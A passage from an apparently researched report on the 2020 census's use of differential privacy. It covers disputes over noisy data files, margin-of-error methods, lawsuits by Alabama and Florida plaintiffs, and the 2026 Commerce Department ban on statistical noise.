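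Officials knew about this problem and expected to recheck any reported fault against the confidential file. Users told boyd and Sarathy that nobody had explained the problem or that they had not understood what it meant. Even when the Bureau did explain it, users had nothing better to compare the data with. Because the national swap rate was secret, boyd and Sarathy had to infer it from the slides of a 2021 talk, and arrived at 2 to 4 percent.

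The settings also kept changing, so users spent months testing versions that the Bureau then replaced. By the time the Bureau produced demonstration data with the final settings, its committee had already chosen them and users could no longer influence the choice. Those data showed only how the system would have treated the 2010 population, so users still couldn't tell from them how far off a particular 2020 figure was.

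A third problem was that post-processing made it harder to work out the margin of error in the published counts. If the Bureau had published the noisy counts unadjusted, anyone could have calculated it. With noise that had a standard deviation of 2.5, for example, about 95 percent of counts would fall within five people of the truth. *An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty* (Ashmead, Hawes and colleagues, 2024) explains that because the adjustments rule out negative numbers, the error in a published count depends on the confidential data as well as on the noise, and no formula gives the margin.

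### The dispute over the noisy measurement files

With access to the noisy measurement file, users could have measured the effect of post-processing. In 2021 Cynthia Dwork, the election lawyer Ruth Greenwood and the political scientist Gary King asked the Bureau to release it by 30 September.

Supporters of differential privacy wanted the file as much as critics did. According to boyd and Sarathy, experts in the method would not fully endorse a system they could not evaluate, and without their approval most privacy groups stayed silent. The Bureau therefore lost support from people who agreed with its aims because it withheld the file.

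Some lawyers and redistricting experts opposed releasing the file of noisy counts. Redistricting relies on treating one set of figures as correct, and they feared that a second set, which included negative numbers, might cause confusion. The file also contained very detailed counts that the Bureau had never meant to publish, and these might reveal facts about a group, such as the racial makeup of a particular prison. But the published privacy budget already covered every noisy count in the file, so releasing the file would not have weakened the guarantee for any individual.

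In July 2022 Justin Phillips, a professor at Columbia University, requested the noisy files for both the 2020 data and the final 2010 demonstration data under the Freedom of Information Act. He sued on 31 October. His lawyers argued in the complaint, *Justin H. Phillips v. United States Bureau of the Census*, that the public did not know how much distortion post-processing had added, and that the distortion could shift political power away from racial minorities.

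The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) refused the request on 1 December. It had deleted the 2010 file in March, along with about 700 other experimental versions of 950 gigabytes each, to save storage. It withheld the 2020 file as confidential under Title 13, citing a ruling from that August that had let it withhold its statewide estimates of uncounted people in group quarters (*Fair Lines Am. Found. Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Com*, 2022, summarised by the U.S. Department of Justice). The Bureau offered Phillips access through a secure research centre if it approved his project, but this would be of little use to a county planner.

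The Bureau changed its position within weeks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal* (2023), the Bureau's committee approved a new run of the system on 2010 data in January 2023 and the release of the noisy 2020 counts in March. The 2010 files came out on 3 April. A week later Phillips dropped his suit in return for a promise of the 2020 redistricting file by 23 August.

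The Bureau released that file in June 2023, 22 months after the redistricting data and seven months after the first congressional elections under the new maps. The file for age, households and housing followed in October. In *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census DHC Noisy Measurement File* (2023), the Bureau warned users not to treat the file's figures as official counts.

It is unclear whether the lawsuit caused the release. Phillips asked the court to make the Bureau pay his legal costs, and the judge refused. According to Blutstein's (2024) summary of the ruling, *Court opinion issued Jan. 22, 2024*, the Bureau had begun preparing to release records well before the records request and had reasonable grounds for denying it. But the agreement gave Phillips a fixed date for the release, which earlier requests had not achieved.

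Few people who obtained the files could use them. The Bureau's chief scientist had told the court that in its original format the file would be "practically unusable by anyone not intimately familiar" with the details of the code. McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023) report in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* that they found about eight pages of documentation and had to copy the meanings of the variables from the program's source code.

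They also had to combine several noisy versions of the same figure. In one of their examples, an area has noisy counts of 204 Hispanic children and 1,812 Hispanic adults, which add up to a Hispanic population of 2,016. Four other sets of counts give their own estimates of that population, and the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the less noisy ones. For a school district, a user must first add up the whole tracts inside it, then the custom block groups in the remaining area, then the leftover blocks. Adding up blocks alone is simpler but gives a much noisier total.

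### Margins of error from repeated runs

The noisy files gave margins of error for the unadjusted counts, but most people use the published counts. Running TopDown many times on the confidential 2020 file and comparing the results would be the obvious way to measure the error in the published counts, but each run would use up more of the privacy budget. Doing 25 runs would multiply the privacy loss by 25.

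Ashmead and colleagues avoided this by running TopDown on its own published output. They treated the published records as the truth, added fresh noise, repeated the adjustments and compared the results with the records they started from. This reveals nothing more about anyone because it doesn't use the confidential file. If the published records are similar enough to the real ones, the errors in the reruns should resemble those in the original run.

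The 90 percent confidence interval is the published count plus or minus 2.015 times the root mean squared error of the reruns. If a town has a published count of 120 older residents and the reruns give an error of 8, the interval runs from 103 to 137. When the reruns err clearly in one direction, a further rule shifts the interval to compensate.

They tested the method on the 2010 census, whose confidential counts they could see. They ran TopDown 100 times on the confidential file and 100 times on one of the resulting outputs, then compared the errors for 301 redistricting statistics at several geographic levels. The two sets of errors generally matched, and the recommended intervals contained the true count at least 90 percent of the time. Twenty-five reruns worked nearly as well as 100, which matters because each run costs about $1,500 for the redistricting data and $10,000 for the more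 detailed file.

The method has several weaknesses:

- It tends to underestimate bias for tracts, blocks and school districts when that bias is large.
- Some intervals for national and state household figures contained the truth less than 90 percent of the time.
- The multiplier of 2.015 and the rule for shifting intervals come from trial and error on the 2010 data, not from theory.
- The intervals cover only the error from TopDown, so they leave out people whom the census missed or counted twice.

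The last omission could mislead a tribal government, because a reservation's interval might be only a few dozen people wide even if census workers had missed 5 percent of its residents.

The Registry of Open Data on AWS now hosts the results of 50 reruns for the 2020 census. *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (U.S. Census Bureau, October 2024) describes the bureau's new resources for calculating intervals as suitable for "experienced users".

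### Fact or estimate

The Bureau's explanations made many users angrier, and boyd and Sarathy argue this was because the two sides disagreed about what census data are. Bureau scientists saw every published table as an estimate, affected by missed households, answers the Bureau had filled in and, since 1990, deliberate noise. To them, differential privacy was a better way to add that noise. Many users treated the published counts as facts. They knew the census missed people, but assumed the tables included everyone who had answered, with their answers unchanged.

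When the Bureau defended the new method by pointing to errors in the old data, these users felt it had misled them for decades. The Bureau had encouraged them to see the data as exact by publishing counts down to the last person. It did so again in 2020, which made noisy estimates look like an ordinary count. According to boyd and Sarathy, more openness could not restore trust while the two sides understood the data so differently.

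Their account explains the shock well, but it doesn't show that the objections rested on a misunderstanding. Many critics understood the proposal and thought it a bad trade. Ruggles and Van Riper, for example, compared the reconstruction experiment with guesswork and concluded that it did not show a credible threat, so they saw no benefit that would justify the loss of accuracy. The bias from post-processing, one of the main complaints at the 2019 workshop, was real, and the Bureau spent much of the next two years reducing it. The National Congress of American Indians asked for specific figures to remain exact, which suggests it understood how noise would affect them.

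Redistricting experts also had a practical reason to prefer a single set of figures, even imperfect ones. A state that must draw districts with equal populations cannot easily do so from a range of possible counts. These experts could accept that the census is an estimate and still want the law to treat it as exact.

The two sides also argued about what the tests proved. Other researchers wrote two rebuttals of Kenny and colleagues' 2021 redistricting study, saying that it had mistaken the swapped data for the truth, and boyd and Sarathy repeated the criticism. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues defended such evaluations in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2023). The criticism is fair for counts by race but weak for total population, which the study used to test whether districts had equal populations.

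### What users do with a margin of error

A study of Wikipedia data offers some evidence on whether earlier margins of error would have helped. For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) watched 15 people with data science experience work with counts of page views by country. The foundation that runs Wikipedia publishes these counts in two forms. One rounds each count up to the next hundred. The other uses differential privacy, adding noise that changes the count by no more than about 36 views 95 percent of the time.

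Each participant read a guide to both datasets, which the researchers had improved with advice from five experts, and attempted three tasks on each:

- Find the most viewed page on a given day and give a 95 percent confidence interval for its true count.
- Give an interval for that page's average daily views over ten days.
- Explain how to work out the chance that two pages with the same published count also had the same true count.

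In the first task, 14 of the 15 participants found the right interval, which they could copy from the guide. Only three understood what happened in the second task. With differential privacy, the errors on different days are independent and partly cancel out, so the margin for a ten-day average shrinks by a factor of √10, from about 36 views to 11. With rounding, the margin does not shrink. Several participants thought that averaging would make the errors accumulate. That happens with a ten-day total, whose margin grows to about 113 views. Participants also struggled with the third task.

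Most participants found rounding easier to understand at first but grew more comfortable with differential privacy as they worked, because they knew how the noise behaved. Some then concluded that the more useful data must be less private, which does not follow.

They also accepted the noise fairly calmly. Many already regarded page views as rough figures, distorted by bots and redirects, which fits boyd and Sarathy's argument that people tolerate noise more easily in data they see as estimates. But little depended on their answers, whereas census counts are used to draw legislative districts that must by law have roughly equal populations. Triedman and colleagues also cite a survey in which economists had little tolerance for error added for privacy, even though they work with uncertain data all the time.

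The study was small, and its authors do not claim that the results apply to data users in general. It also had no comparison group without the guide, so it can't show how much the stated margins improved people's work. But it suggests that a margin printed beside each census count would have helped a planner who needed exactly that count. It would have helped much less with a total for several blocks or a death rate, both common uses of census data.

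For such calculations, Triedman and colleagues recommend software that keeps track of the noise automatically. This is even more necessary for the census than for Wikipedia, because post-processing links the errors in neighbouring places and the simple rule for independent errors no longer holds. The 50 reruns make such software possible. A program can find the uncertainty in a flood zone's population by adding up the zone's blocks in each rerun and measuring how far the totals fall from the published one. The table-building software Cantabular has an online demonstration of this kind, *Build 2020 census cross-tabulations with confidence intervals*, which lets users make their own tables with 90 percent intervals for four states.

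## What the courts decided

Two lawsuits challenged the noise added to census data, but neither produced a ruling on whether it was legal. Alabama sued in 2021, before the Bureau had published any of the noisy 2020 data, and the judges found the challenge premature. In the second case, the judges found that Republican groups in Florida, who sued in 2025, had waited too long.

### Who may sue, and when

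Most of the argument in both cases was about three preliminary rules. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. A claim is ripe once the dispute no longer depends on events that may never happen. A limitation period is a deadline for suing, usually counted from when the claim arises.

Congress tried to make census challenges easier in 1997 with Section 209. Anyone "aggrieved by the use of any statistical method" that breaks the law can sue under it, including every member of Congress and residents of any state whose representation could change. Three judges hear the case, and the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Congress also wrote into the law that courts could hardly give meaningful relief once a census was over, but it set no deadline for suing.

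In 1999 the Supreme Court decided a challenge to the Bureau's plan to use sampling in the 2000 census. The count had not begun, but the Court held that an Indiana voter had standing because an expert had calculated that Indiana was virtually certain to lose a House seat under the plan. Congress had also declared the plan final enough for courts to review. A challenge can therefore succeed before a census if the plan is fixed and someone can calculate the harm.

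### Alabama's challenge

Alabama, one of its congressmen, Robert Aderholt, and two voters sued in March 2021. They complained that the Bureau would miss the legal deadline for redistricting data, and that the noise would make the data unfit for drawing districts with equal populations. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the Bureau from using differential privacy during the case.

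The Bureau's main evidence was Abowd's declaration about the reconstruction attack. Alabama's evidence came from demonstration data, and the government pointed out how small some of the measured effects were. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting the Bureau. According to EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021), the brief called differential privacy "the only credible technique" against re-identification.

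In late June the court denied the injunction and dismissed many of the claims. It considered the harm from the noise speculative because the Bureau had not yet released the redistricting data. Alabama did not appeal, and it dropped the case in September, a few weeks after the data came out.

The judges had good reason to be cautious. The Bureau had chosen its final settings only three weeks before the ruling, and those settings made the errors in congressional districts far smaller. A court that relied on the earlier data would have greatly overstated the harm to those districts. But the Bureau controlled when it would finalize the settings. In 1999 the plaintiffs could calculate their loss from a published plan, whereas Alabama had to predict the effect of settings that the Bureau was still changing.

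### Florida's first complaint

The Florida suit began on 15 September 2025, when two local Republican groups and their presidents sued President Trump's Department of Commerce. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, joined them in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers included America First Legal, a nonprofit law firm created by Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, as Straight Arrow News' *GOP takes fight to overturn Florida's 2020 census to Supreme Court* reports.

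A retirees' organisation and two students asked to join the case as defendants. The government opposed this, but the court let them in, according to the timeline in *Florida Census Statistical Method Challenge*, a page by Democracy Docket, which supports the defence. These intervenors, not the government, filed the motion that ended the first round.

The plaintiffs challenged differential privacy and a separate procedure called group quarters imputation. During the pandemic, thousands of dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that might have had residents reported no population. The Bureau estimated the missing numbers with a regression based on other group quarters. The plaintiffs wanted a new 2020 census report without either method and an order barring the Bureau from using them in 2030.

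On 3 February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the complaint. Because Section 209 sets no deadline for lawsuits, the judges applied the general four-year limit for claims under federal laws passed after 1 December 1990. The Bureau had released the state totals on 26 April 2021 and the redistricting file on 12 August 2021. Even counting from the later date, the plaintiffs sued 34 days too late.

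The plaintiffs argued that they could not have sued before March 2022, when Florida finished drawing its new districts. The judges replied that the plaintiffs had also alleged a loss of Electoral College votes, and the April 2021 totals had already determined Florida's number of votes. The plaintiffs also argued that their injury was continuing. The judges answered that only continuing unlawful conduct extends the deadline to sue, not the lasting effects of a completed act.

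The judges also held that the four years ran from the Bureau's conduct, not from when the plaintiffs discovered the harm. The rule might be different if the Bureau had hidden what it was doing, but nobody claimed it had hidden the "well-documented and publicized methods" of the 2020 census. The Bureau's openness about differential privacy therefore made a late suit harder to excuse. A challenge to swapping, whose details the Bureau kept secret, might have raised a more difficult question.

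### Whether the noise cost Florida seats

The complaint alleged that the two methods together had caused an undercount that deprived Florida of two House seats. Differential privacy could not have contributed to such a loss, because seats are allocated using state totals, which were among the invariants. The Bureau published Florida's total of 21,538,187 residents without noise. The noise could only make some parts of the state look larger and others smaller.

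The intervenors argued this in *Intervenor defendants reply in support of their motion to dismiss* (2025). They added that the plaintiffs had no facts to suggest that their districts had too many people compared with others in Florida, which is the kind of harm the noise could cause.

In the February ruling, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that both methods had caused the undercount. They reasoned that the Bureau must then have used the methods before it released the April totals, which was enough to show that the suit was late. In a footnote, they said they were not deciding whether the complaint had properly established that the methods caused the undercount.

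The dispute about Florida's seats combined several possible causes, which had different effects.

| Alleged cause | Effect on the state total | Could it explain a lost seat? |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | None | No |
| Group quarters imputation | Added people to the counts of states with missing data | Possible in principle, but no court examined it |
| Imputing people in homes that did not respond | Added people in Florida and elsewhere | Unlikely, because Florida's rate was slightly above the national one |
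| People the census missed | Lowered Florida's total by an estimated 3.48 percent | Possible, but it has nothing to do with noise |

Florida's estimated undercount of 3.48 percent, or about 760,000 people, comes from the Post-Enumeration Survey. The American Redistricting Project, a nonprofit, calculated that Florida would have gained two seats if every state's total had been adjusted to match the survey. But the survey is a sample, and federal law does not allow sampling for apportionment, so the Bureau could not legally have used it to allocate seats. The plaintiffs' best evidence of a lost seat was therefore a statistical estimate, although they objected to statistical methods in the census.

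### The second dismissal

The plaintiffs filed a new complaint on 17 February 2026 that dropped their challenge to differential privacy. They now claimed one lost seat and blamed the Bureau's use of imputation during the pandemic. They mainly challenged whole-person imputation, in which the Bureau fills in everything about a person from administrative records or from similar people nearby. The 2020 census included 10.9 million people imputed this way, 3.4 percent of the count. The plaintiffs also claimed that the Bureau had missed 18.8 million people, and asked the court to order it to account for them by contacting them directly.

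Two of the three judges dismissed this complaint on 7 July. They first held, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026), that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that imputation caused the undercount. Imputation replaces a blank with an estimate of the people living at an address, so it normally raises the count. Imputed people made up 3.6 percent of the count in Florida and 3.4 percent nationally. Removing them everywhere would reduce Florida's share of the national population by roughly 0.2 percent, equivalent to losing about 45,000 residents, so the requested correction would probably have made Florida's position worse.

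The judges also doubted that any order could repair the alleged harm so late. In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the Supreme Court had allowed a challenge after a census, but Utah sued quickly, before anyone had been elected under the new apportionment. By July 2026, 44 states had redrawn their congressional districts and the country had held two federal elections since the census. Finding 18.8 million people the Bureau had failed to reach six years earlier seemed close to impossible. Even with new totals, the President would have had to send Congress a new apportionment, and the court could not order him to.

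The plaintiffs' claims about money and information failed too. They had not shown that the agencies running federal programmes would change their payments if the Bureau issued new figures. Donalds said he needed accurate data for his work in Congress, but he did not name any vote he would have cast differently.

In the new complaint, the plaintiffs also tried to avoid the four-year limit by relying on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, which allows six years. The judges held that plaintiffs cannot use that law to repeat claims for which Section 209 already provides a procedure. They also held that the plaintiffs could not base their challenge on a Bureau plan from February 2022, because the plan only described what the Bureau had already done. They dismissed the case with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs cannot file it again.

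Judge Steven Merryday dissented. He wrote that Congress had given residents and members of Congress an explicit right to sue, and that the court should have heard expert evidence before deciding whether they had been harmed. He thought the majority had accepted the Bureau's account of imputation too readily. His case for expert evidence is reasonable, and his own error about the survey partly supports it. The survey's 90 percent range for Florida was an undercount of 1.98 to 4.98 percent. Values near the middle of that range fit the survey better than values near the ends, but he wrote that all values in the range were equally likely.

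### The appeal

Three days later, the plaintiffs gave notice that they would appeal to the Supreme Court (America First Legal, *Notice of Appeal of Orders Granting Motions to Dismiss*, 2026). The Court can decline most cases, but it must rule on a direct appeal like this one, even if only to find that it lacks jurisdiction.

On 14 October the government and the intervenors each asked the justices to uphold the dismissal without a full hearing. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* raises the questions of whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued too late. The administration was defending the 2020 results in court four months after its Commerce Department had banned noise in new statistics. These positions are compatible because an agency can stop using a method and still oppose reopening a finished census.

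The Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Howard W. Lutnick* (2026), No. 26-205, lists the appeal for the justices' private conference on 13 November. If the justices affirm without a hearing, lower courts must follow the result, but the Supreme Court will not have endorsed the reasoning behind it. The appeal cannot directly settle whether differential privacy was lawful, because the plaintiffs removed it from their complaint in February.

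### Too early and then too late

Neither case ruled out a challenge to the noise. Under the Florida court's reasoning, someone harmed by the redistricting file could sue between 12 August 2021 and 12 August 2025. Alabama could have continued its case when that period began, and the Florida groups sued about a month after it ended.

The period in which a suit could have achieved much was shorter than the deadline for suing allowed, because the first congressional elections under the new maps took place in November 2022, 15 months after the file came out. The Bureau released the noisy counts and the files for calculating margins of error only after those elections. A voter who suspected that the noise had distorted a district could sue before the elections with little evidence, or wait for better evidence and ask a court to undo maps already in use. The late release did not extend the deadline,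 which ran from the Bureau's conduct.

Correcting the noise would be easier than correcting an undercount, because the Bureau still has the confidential records and could publish more accurate tables without contacting anyone. However, new tables would reveal more about the people counted, and no later ruling could make that information secret again. States would also have to decide whether to redraw their districts. A court would therefore have good reason to hesitate before ordering new tables, even if the suit were filed on time.

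The same difficulty affects the 2030 census. The Florida plaintiffs' first complaint also asked the court to ban both methods in 2030. The intervenors, who argued that the challenge to the 2020 census came too late, replied that the request about 2030 was not yet ripe. Merryday, who agreed with the February dismissal, wrote separately that Congress had designed Section 209 mainly for suits brought before a census. He suggested that the Bureau's operational plan for 2030, already public, might be final enough to challenge. If other judges agree, opponents of a method could sue while the Bureau can still change it. They would still need to show a likely injury, which would be hard in a challenge to noise until the Bureau had announced its settings.

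### What remains undecided

No judge in either case decided whether noisy local counts satisfy the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration" when the state totals are exact. In *Utah v. Evans*, the Supreme Court held that the Bureau's use of imputation in the 2000 census was constitutional and was not the kind of sampling that federal law forbids. The intervenors relied on that decision in their *Intervenor defendants opposition to plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025). Their argument against the sampling claim looks strong, because sampling estimates a whole population from part of it, whereas the Bureau added noise after it had finished counting and did not change the apportionment totals. But *Evans* was about filling in missing people, not deliberately changing the counts of people who had answered, so it does not settle every objection to the noise.

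The judges also did not decide what Title 13's confidentiality rule requires. Neither case reached a ruling on the merits, which might have forced a court to consider whether the reconstruction experiment had revealed a real danger and whether the Bureau had adequately justified its choice of ε. Neither court had found the method unlawful, and the Commerce Department was not carrying out a court order when it banned noise in June 2026.

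## The 2026 ban on statistical noise

The researchers who first objected to differential privacy wanted more accurate figures for small places. The dispute then spread from statistics to immigration and the control of Congress. In June 2026, an order banned both differential privacy and swapping, which some of those researchers had considered safe enough. The order will probably leave small places with fewer figures.

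### From data users to national politics

Academic data users were among the first opponents. In *Differential Privacy and Census Data*, Ruggles, Fitch and colleagues (2019) presented their concerns about social and economic research to economists. The Markup reported that by 2021 many states and civil rights groups were arguing that the method had damaged the census and that minority groups were worst affected. Sixteen states backed Alabama's lawsuit that year. These opponents had little else in common, but they all complained mainly about the quality of local data.

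The Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, made a different case. Its founder, Russell Vought, now directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics. In 2025 the group proposed reissuing the 2020 census results without differential privacy and without noncitizens, according to *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, a blog post from Georgetown CCF, a health policy centre. The group also complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the Bureau used differential privacy.

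That complaint is about something the guarantee was meant to do. Title 13 protects answers about citizenship as much as any others. The Bureau keeps the original responses, so the noise hid nothing from it.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, brought the issue to a much larger audience in October 2025, when he wrote on X that the Biden administration had used "a shady 'privacy' formula" that miscounted 14 states and gave Democrats extra seats. He made similar claims in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The post has had more than 8.5 million views, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*. One activist who spread it described "a secret algorithm", although the Bureau had published the code.

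The allegation about seats was false, because the state totals contained no noise. The figure of 14 states probably comes from the Post-Enumeration Survey, which found significant undercounts or overcounts in that many states, none of them caused by noise. The Bureau had announced the method in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term. Ruggles had opposed the method for years, but he rejected the political case against it, telling Talking Points Memo that getting rid of it would have "no impact on anything political".

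### What the order requires

The Department of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26 on 4 June 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment period. The order sorts disclosure avoidance into three categories.

| Category | Definition in the order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or using ranges | Preferred for every product |
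| Suppression | Expressly redacting certain values | Last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or it would make a product substantially less accurate or usable |
| Noise infusion | Modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries | Banned |

The order covers every statistical product released to the public by the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's GDP. It does not cover existing publications or data that these agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Staff can still use other methods in working papers that carry a disclaimer, as can outside researchers who work with confidential data in secure centres.

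The Census Bureau decided that the definition of noise covered swapping, although a literal reading might have excluded it because swapping moves real records around and adds no random values. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, justified the decision at a statisticians' conference in August. He said that academic researchers and the Bureau itself had long classed swapping as noise infusion, and that it changes the values in protected records (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). The Bureau also barred the use of synthetic data (records that a statistical model generates to replace real ones) as the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data for purposes such as testing code.

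The ban therefore does not bring back the 2010 method. The last redistricting file without added noise came from the 1980 census, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). That file had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block figures for only some areas.

The Bureau still allows one kind of randomness, probabilistic rounding, for some products, though not for the 2030 census. For example, it could publish a count of 7 as 5 with 60 percent probability and as 10 with 40 percent probability, which averages to 7. The Bureau allows this because, it says, rounding leaves the underlying records intact. But TopDown also left the confidential file intact and added noise to counts taken from it, so this reason doesn't distinguish the two methods. A better reason might be that rounding has a known maximum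 error.

The ban also covers business statistics, which played little part in the census dispute. County Business Patterns, which counts firms and jobs by industry and county, used noise for years, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators have used it since 2002. Differential privacy itself had protected the Bureau's commuting maps since 2008, a decade before the Bureau announced it for the census.

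### Accuracy and trust

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* defends the order as "a positive shift". Noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy, and the order makes accuracy the top priority. At the August conference, acting director George Cook described the order as a blunt statement that the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials added that noise is hard to explain, whereas users can see how coarsening and suppression have changed a table.

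The officials have a good point about visibility. County planners waited about three years for margins of error on the 2020 redistricting counts, whereas anyone can see that a figure rounded to the nearest ten may be off by up to five. Their claim about accuracy is weaker, because Laplace noise at an ε of 1 keeps 95 percent of counts within three of the truth, so it often distorts a count less than rounding to the nearest ten does. Jarosz and colleagues write that the officials supported their case with anecdotes and no solid research.

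Cook also said that the Bureau still interprets Title 13 as it did before and still considers reconstruction of people's answers unacceptable. To keep the same level of protection without noise, the Bureau has to publish less detail. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, told the audience that consequences were unavoidable.

The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, ask for public comments and make decisions in 2028. The data will include a simulated version of the confidential file, so outsiders will know the true answer for every simulated resident. In 2019, they had to compare the new tables with swapped ones.

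The American Community Survey will change gradually because its most detailed tables combine five years of responses. The file for 2021 to 2025 will mix four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. The first five-year file without noise will cover 2025 to 2029.

### How subtraction defeats coarsening

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a blog post co-signed by other researchers, argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. To show that coarsening can fail to protect anyone, the post extends an example by Nathan Goldschlag, a former Bureau economist. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of brewery staff in one town would reveal a single firm's figure, so the agency publishes only totals that cover at least two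 firms. The numbers below are invented.

| Published total | Businesses covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both in North Bend | 17 |
| B | Both in South Bend | 28 |
| C | Both breweries | 32 |
| D | Both bottling companies | 13 |
| E | The two publicly owned firms: North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company | 20 |

With only the first four totals, and at least one employee per firm, North Bend's brewery could have any number of employees from 5 to 16. The fifth total settles it. Adding C and E counts that brewery twice and each of the South Bend businesses once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend businesses and leaves twice the brewery's staff:

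32 + 20 − 28 = 24, so the brewery has 12 employees.

The other three firms then have 5, 20 and 8. Requiring more firms in each total would not solve the problem, because a total for four firms minus a total for three of them gives the fourth firm's figure.

Suppression is also difficult because protecting one total requires withholding others. If the agency withheld only total A, anyone could recover it by adding C and D to get the county's 45 employees, then subtracting B.

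Rounding helps more. If every total is rounded to the nearest ten, the published figures are 20, 30, 30, 10 and 20, and the brewery could have between 8 and 16 employees. Another published table could narrow the range, and whether it is wide enough is a matter of judgment.

Noise works differently. In an article for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, Goldschlag explains that County Business Patterns multiplied each firm's employment by a random factor before adding up the totals. If that turned the brewery's 12 employees into 13, a competitor who did the subtraction correctly would still get 13. In a county with 20 breweries, the random changes would largely cancel out, and the total would stay close to the true figure.

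This simpler kind of noise puts no proven limit on what someone can learn. With differential privacy, the Bureau could calculate how much a sixth total would weaken the protection, but no general rule allows that calculation for coarsening and suppression. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace formal privacy accounting. For now it plans to assess risks case by case, so the protection will depend on whether its staff think of the right attacks.

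### Small places and small groups

Coarsening removes the most detail where there are few people or firms, because small counts are the most likely to expose someone. Goldschlag expects that figures for a county with a handful of breweries might be published only as part of a state total. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from an association of data users, notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county tables may be hard to publish. Schools that use the number of children at each age for planning might get only counts for five-year or ten-year age groups.

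For many purposes, a noisy local figure is better than an exact one for a wider area. A tribal government planning a nursery for about 60 children can manage with a count that is off by ten, but an exact count for the whole county is of very little use to it. The ban will improve accuracy mainly for larger places, where the noise was already small compared with the counts.

Small towns might get exact population totals again. A town's total reveals little about any resident, so the Bureau could perhaps publish it unaltered, as it did under swapping. That would answer the critics' best complaint about the 2020 tables. But the order does not guarantee it, and the Bureau has not yet decided which tables it will publish for 2030.

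Researchers who need more detail can apply to use confidential data in secure centres. That takes money and staff time, and small rural governments are the least likely to have either. Census evaluators may also lose detail. They use county populations by age to estimate how many young children the census missed, and the new rules could prevent the Bureau from publishing some of those estimates.

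The administration has been circulating a draft rule that would remove questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main 2030 census form. Leaked planning documents cite the ban on noise as one reason, on the grounds that the Bureau should not collect sensitive answers it may be unable to protect. If the Bureau adopts the rule, the census will produce no new counts by race, not even coarse ones, for the groups whose inaccurate death rates had been an argument against differential privacy.

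Some of this may not happen. Goldschlag, who spent nearly 17 years at the Bureau, thinks statistical agencies often withhold more than the law requires and that political leaders may reasonably push them to publish more. In early 2022 the Bureau planned to coarsen the public records from its monthly employment survey, then found less damaging methods after users objected. It could also find less damaging methods for the 2030 tables, but it now has fewer to choose from.

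### Delays and opposition

The Bureau of Economic Analysis followed the new policy within a week, in a 10 June release on foreign investment. The first serious delay came in August, when the Census Bureau said it could not yet set a date for the latest one-year figures from the American Community Survey (*Census Bureau Releases Schedule for Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Statistics*, 2026). It was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The table compares the survey's releases with the previous year's.

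| Product | Previous release | Latest release or plan |
|---|---|---|
| One-year estimates, for areas of 65,000 or more people | 11 September 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| One-year supplemental estimates, for areas of 20,000 or more | 4 December 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| One-year sample of individual records | 4 December 2025 | No date as of 13 October 2026 |
| Five-year estimates, for all areas | 29 January 2026 | January 2027 |

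The earlier dates come from a U.S. Census Bureau presentation, and the October date comes from the bureau's *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2026). Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that helps distribute census data, reported that the sample of individual records had no release date. The five-year plan comes from the bureau's *Census Bureau Statement on 2021-2025 American Community Survey 5-Year Estimates* (2026), issued on 4 December.

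The order has clearly delayed only the main one-year estimates, by about seven weeks. The supplemental estimates came out earlier than the year before. The five-year estimates normally appear in December, but the previous set was also delayed until January, and the Bureau has given no reason for the latest date. Officials said in August that they would not discontinue any product because of the order. The harm so far is therefore mostly delay and uncertainty. The larger losses that critics predict would come with the 2030 census.

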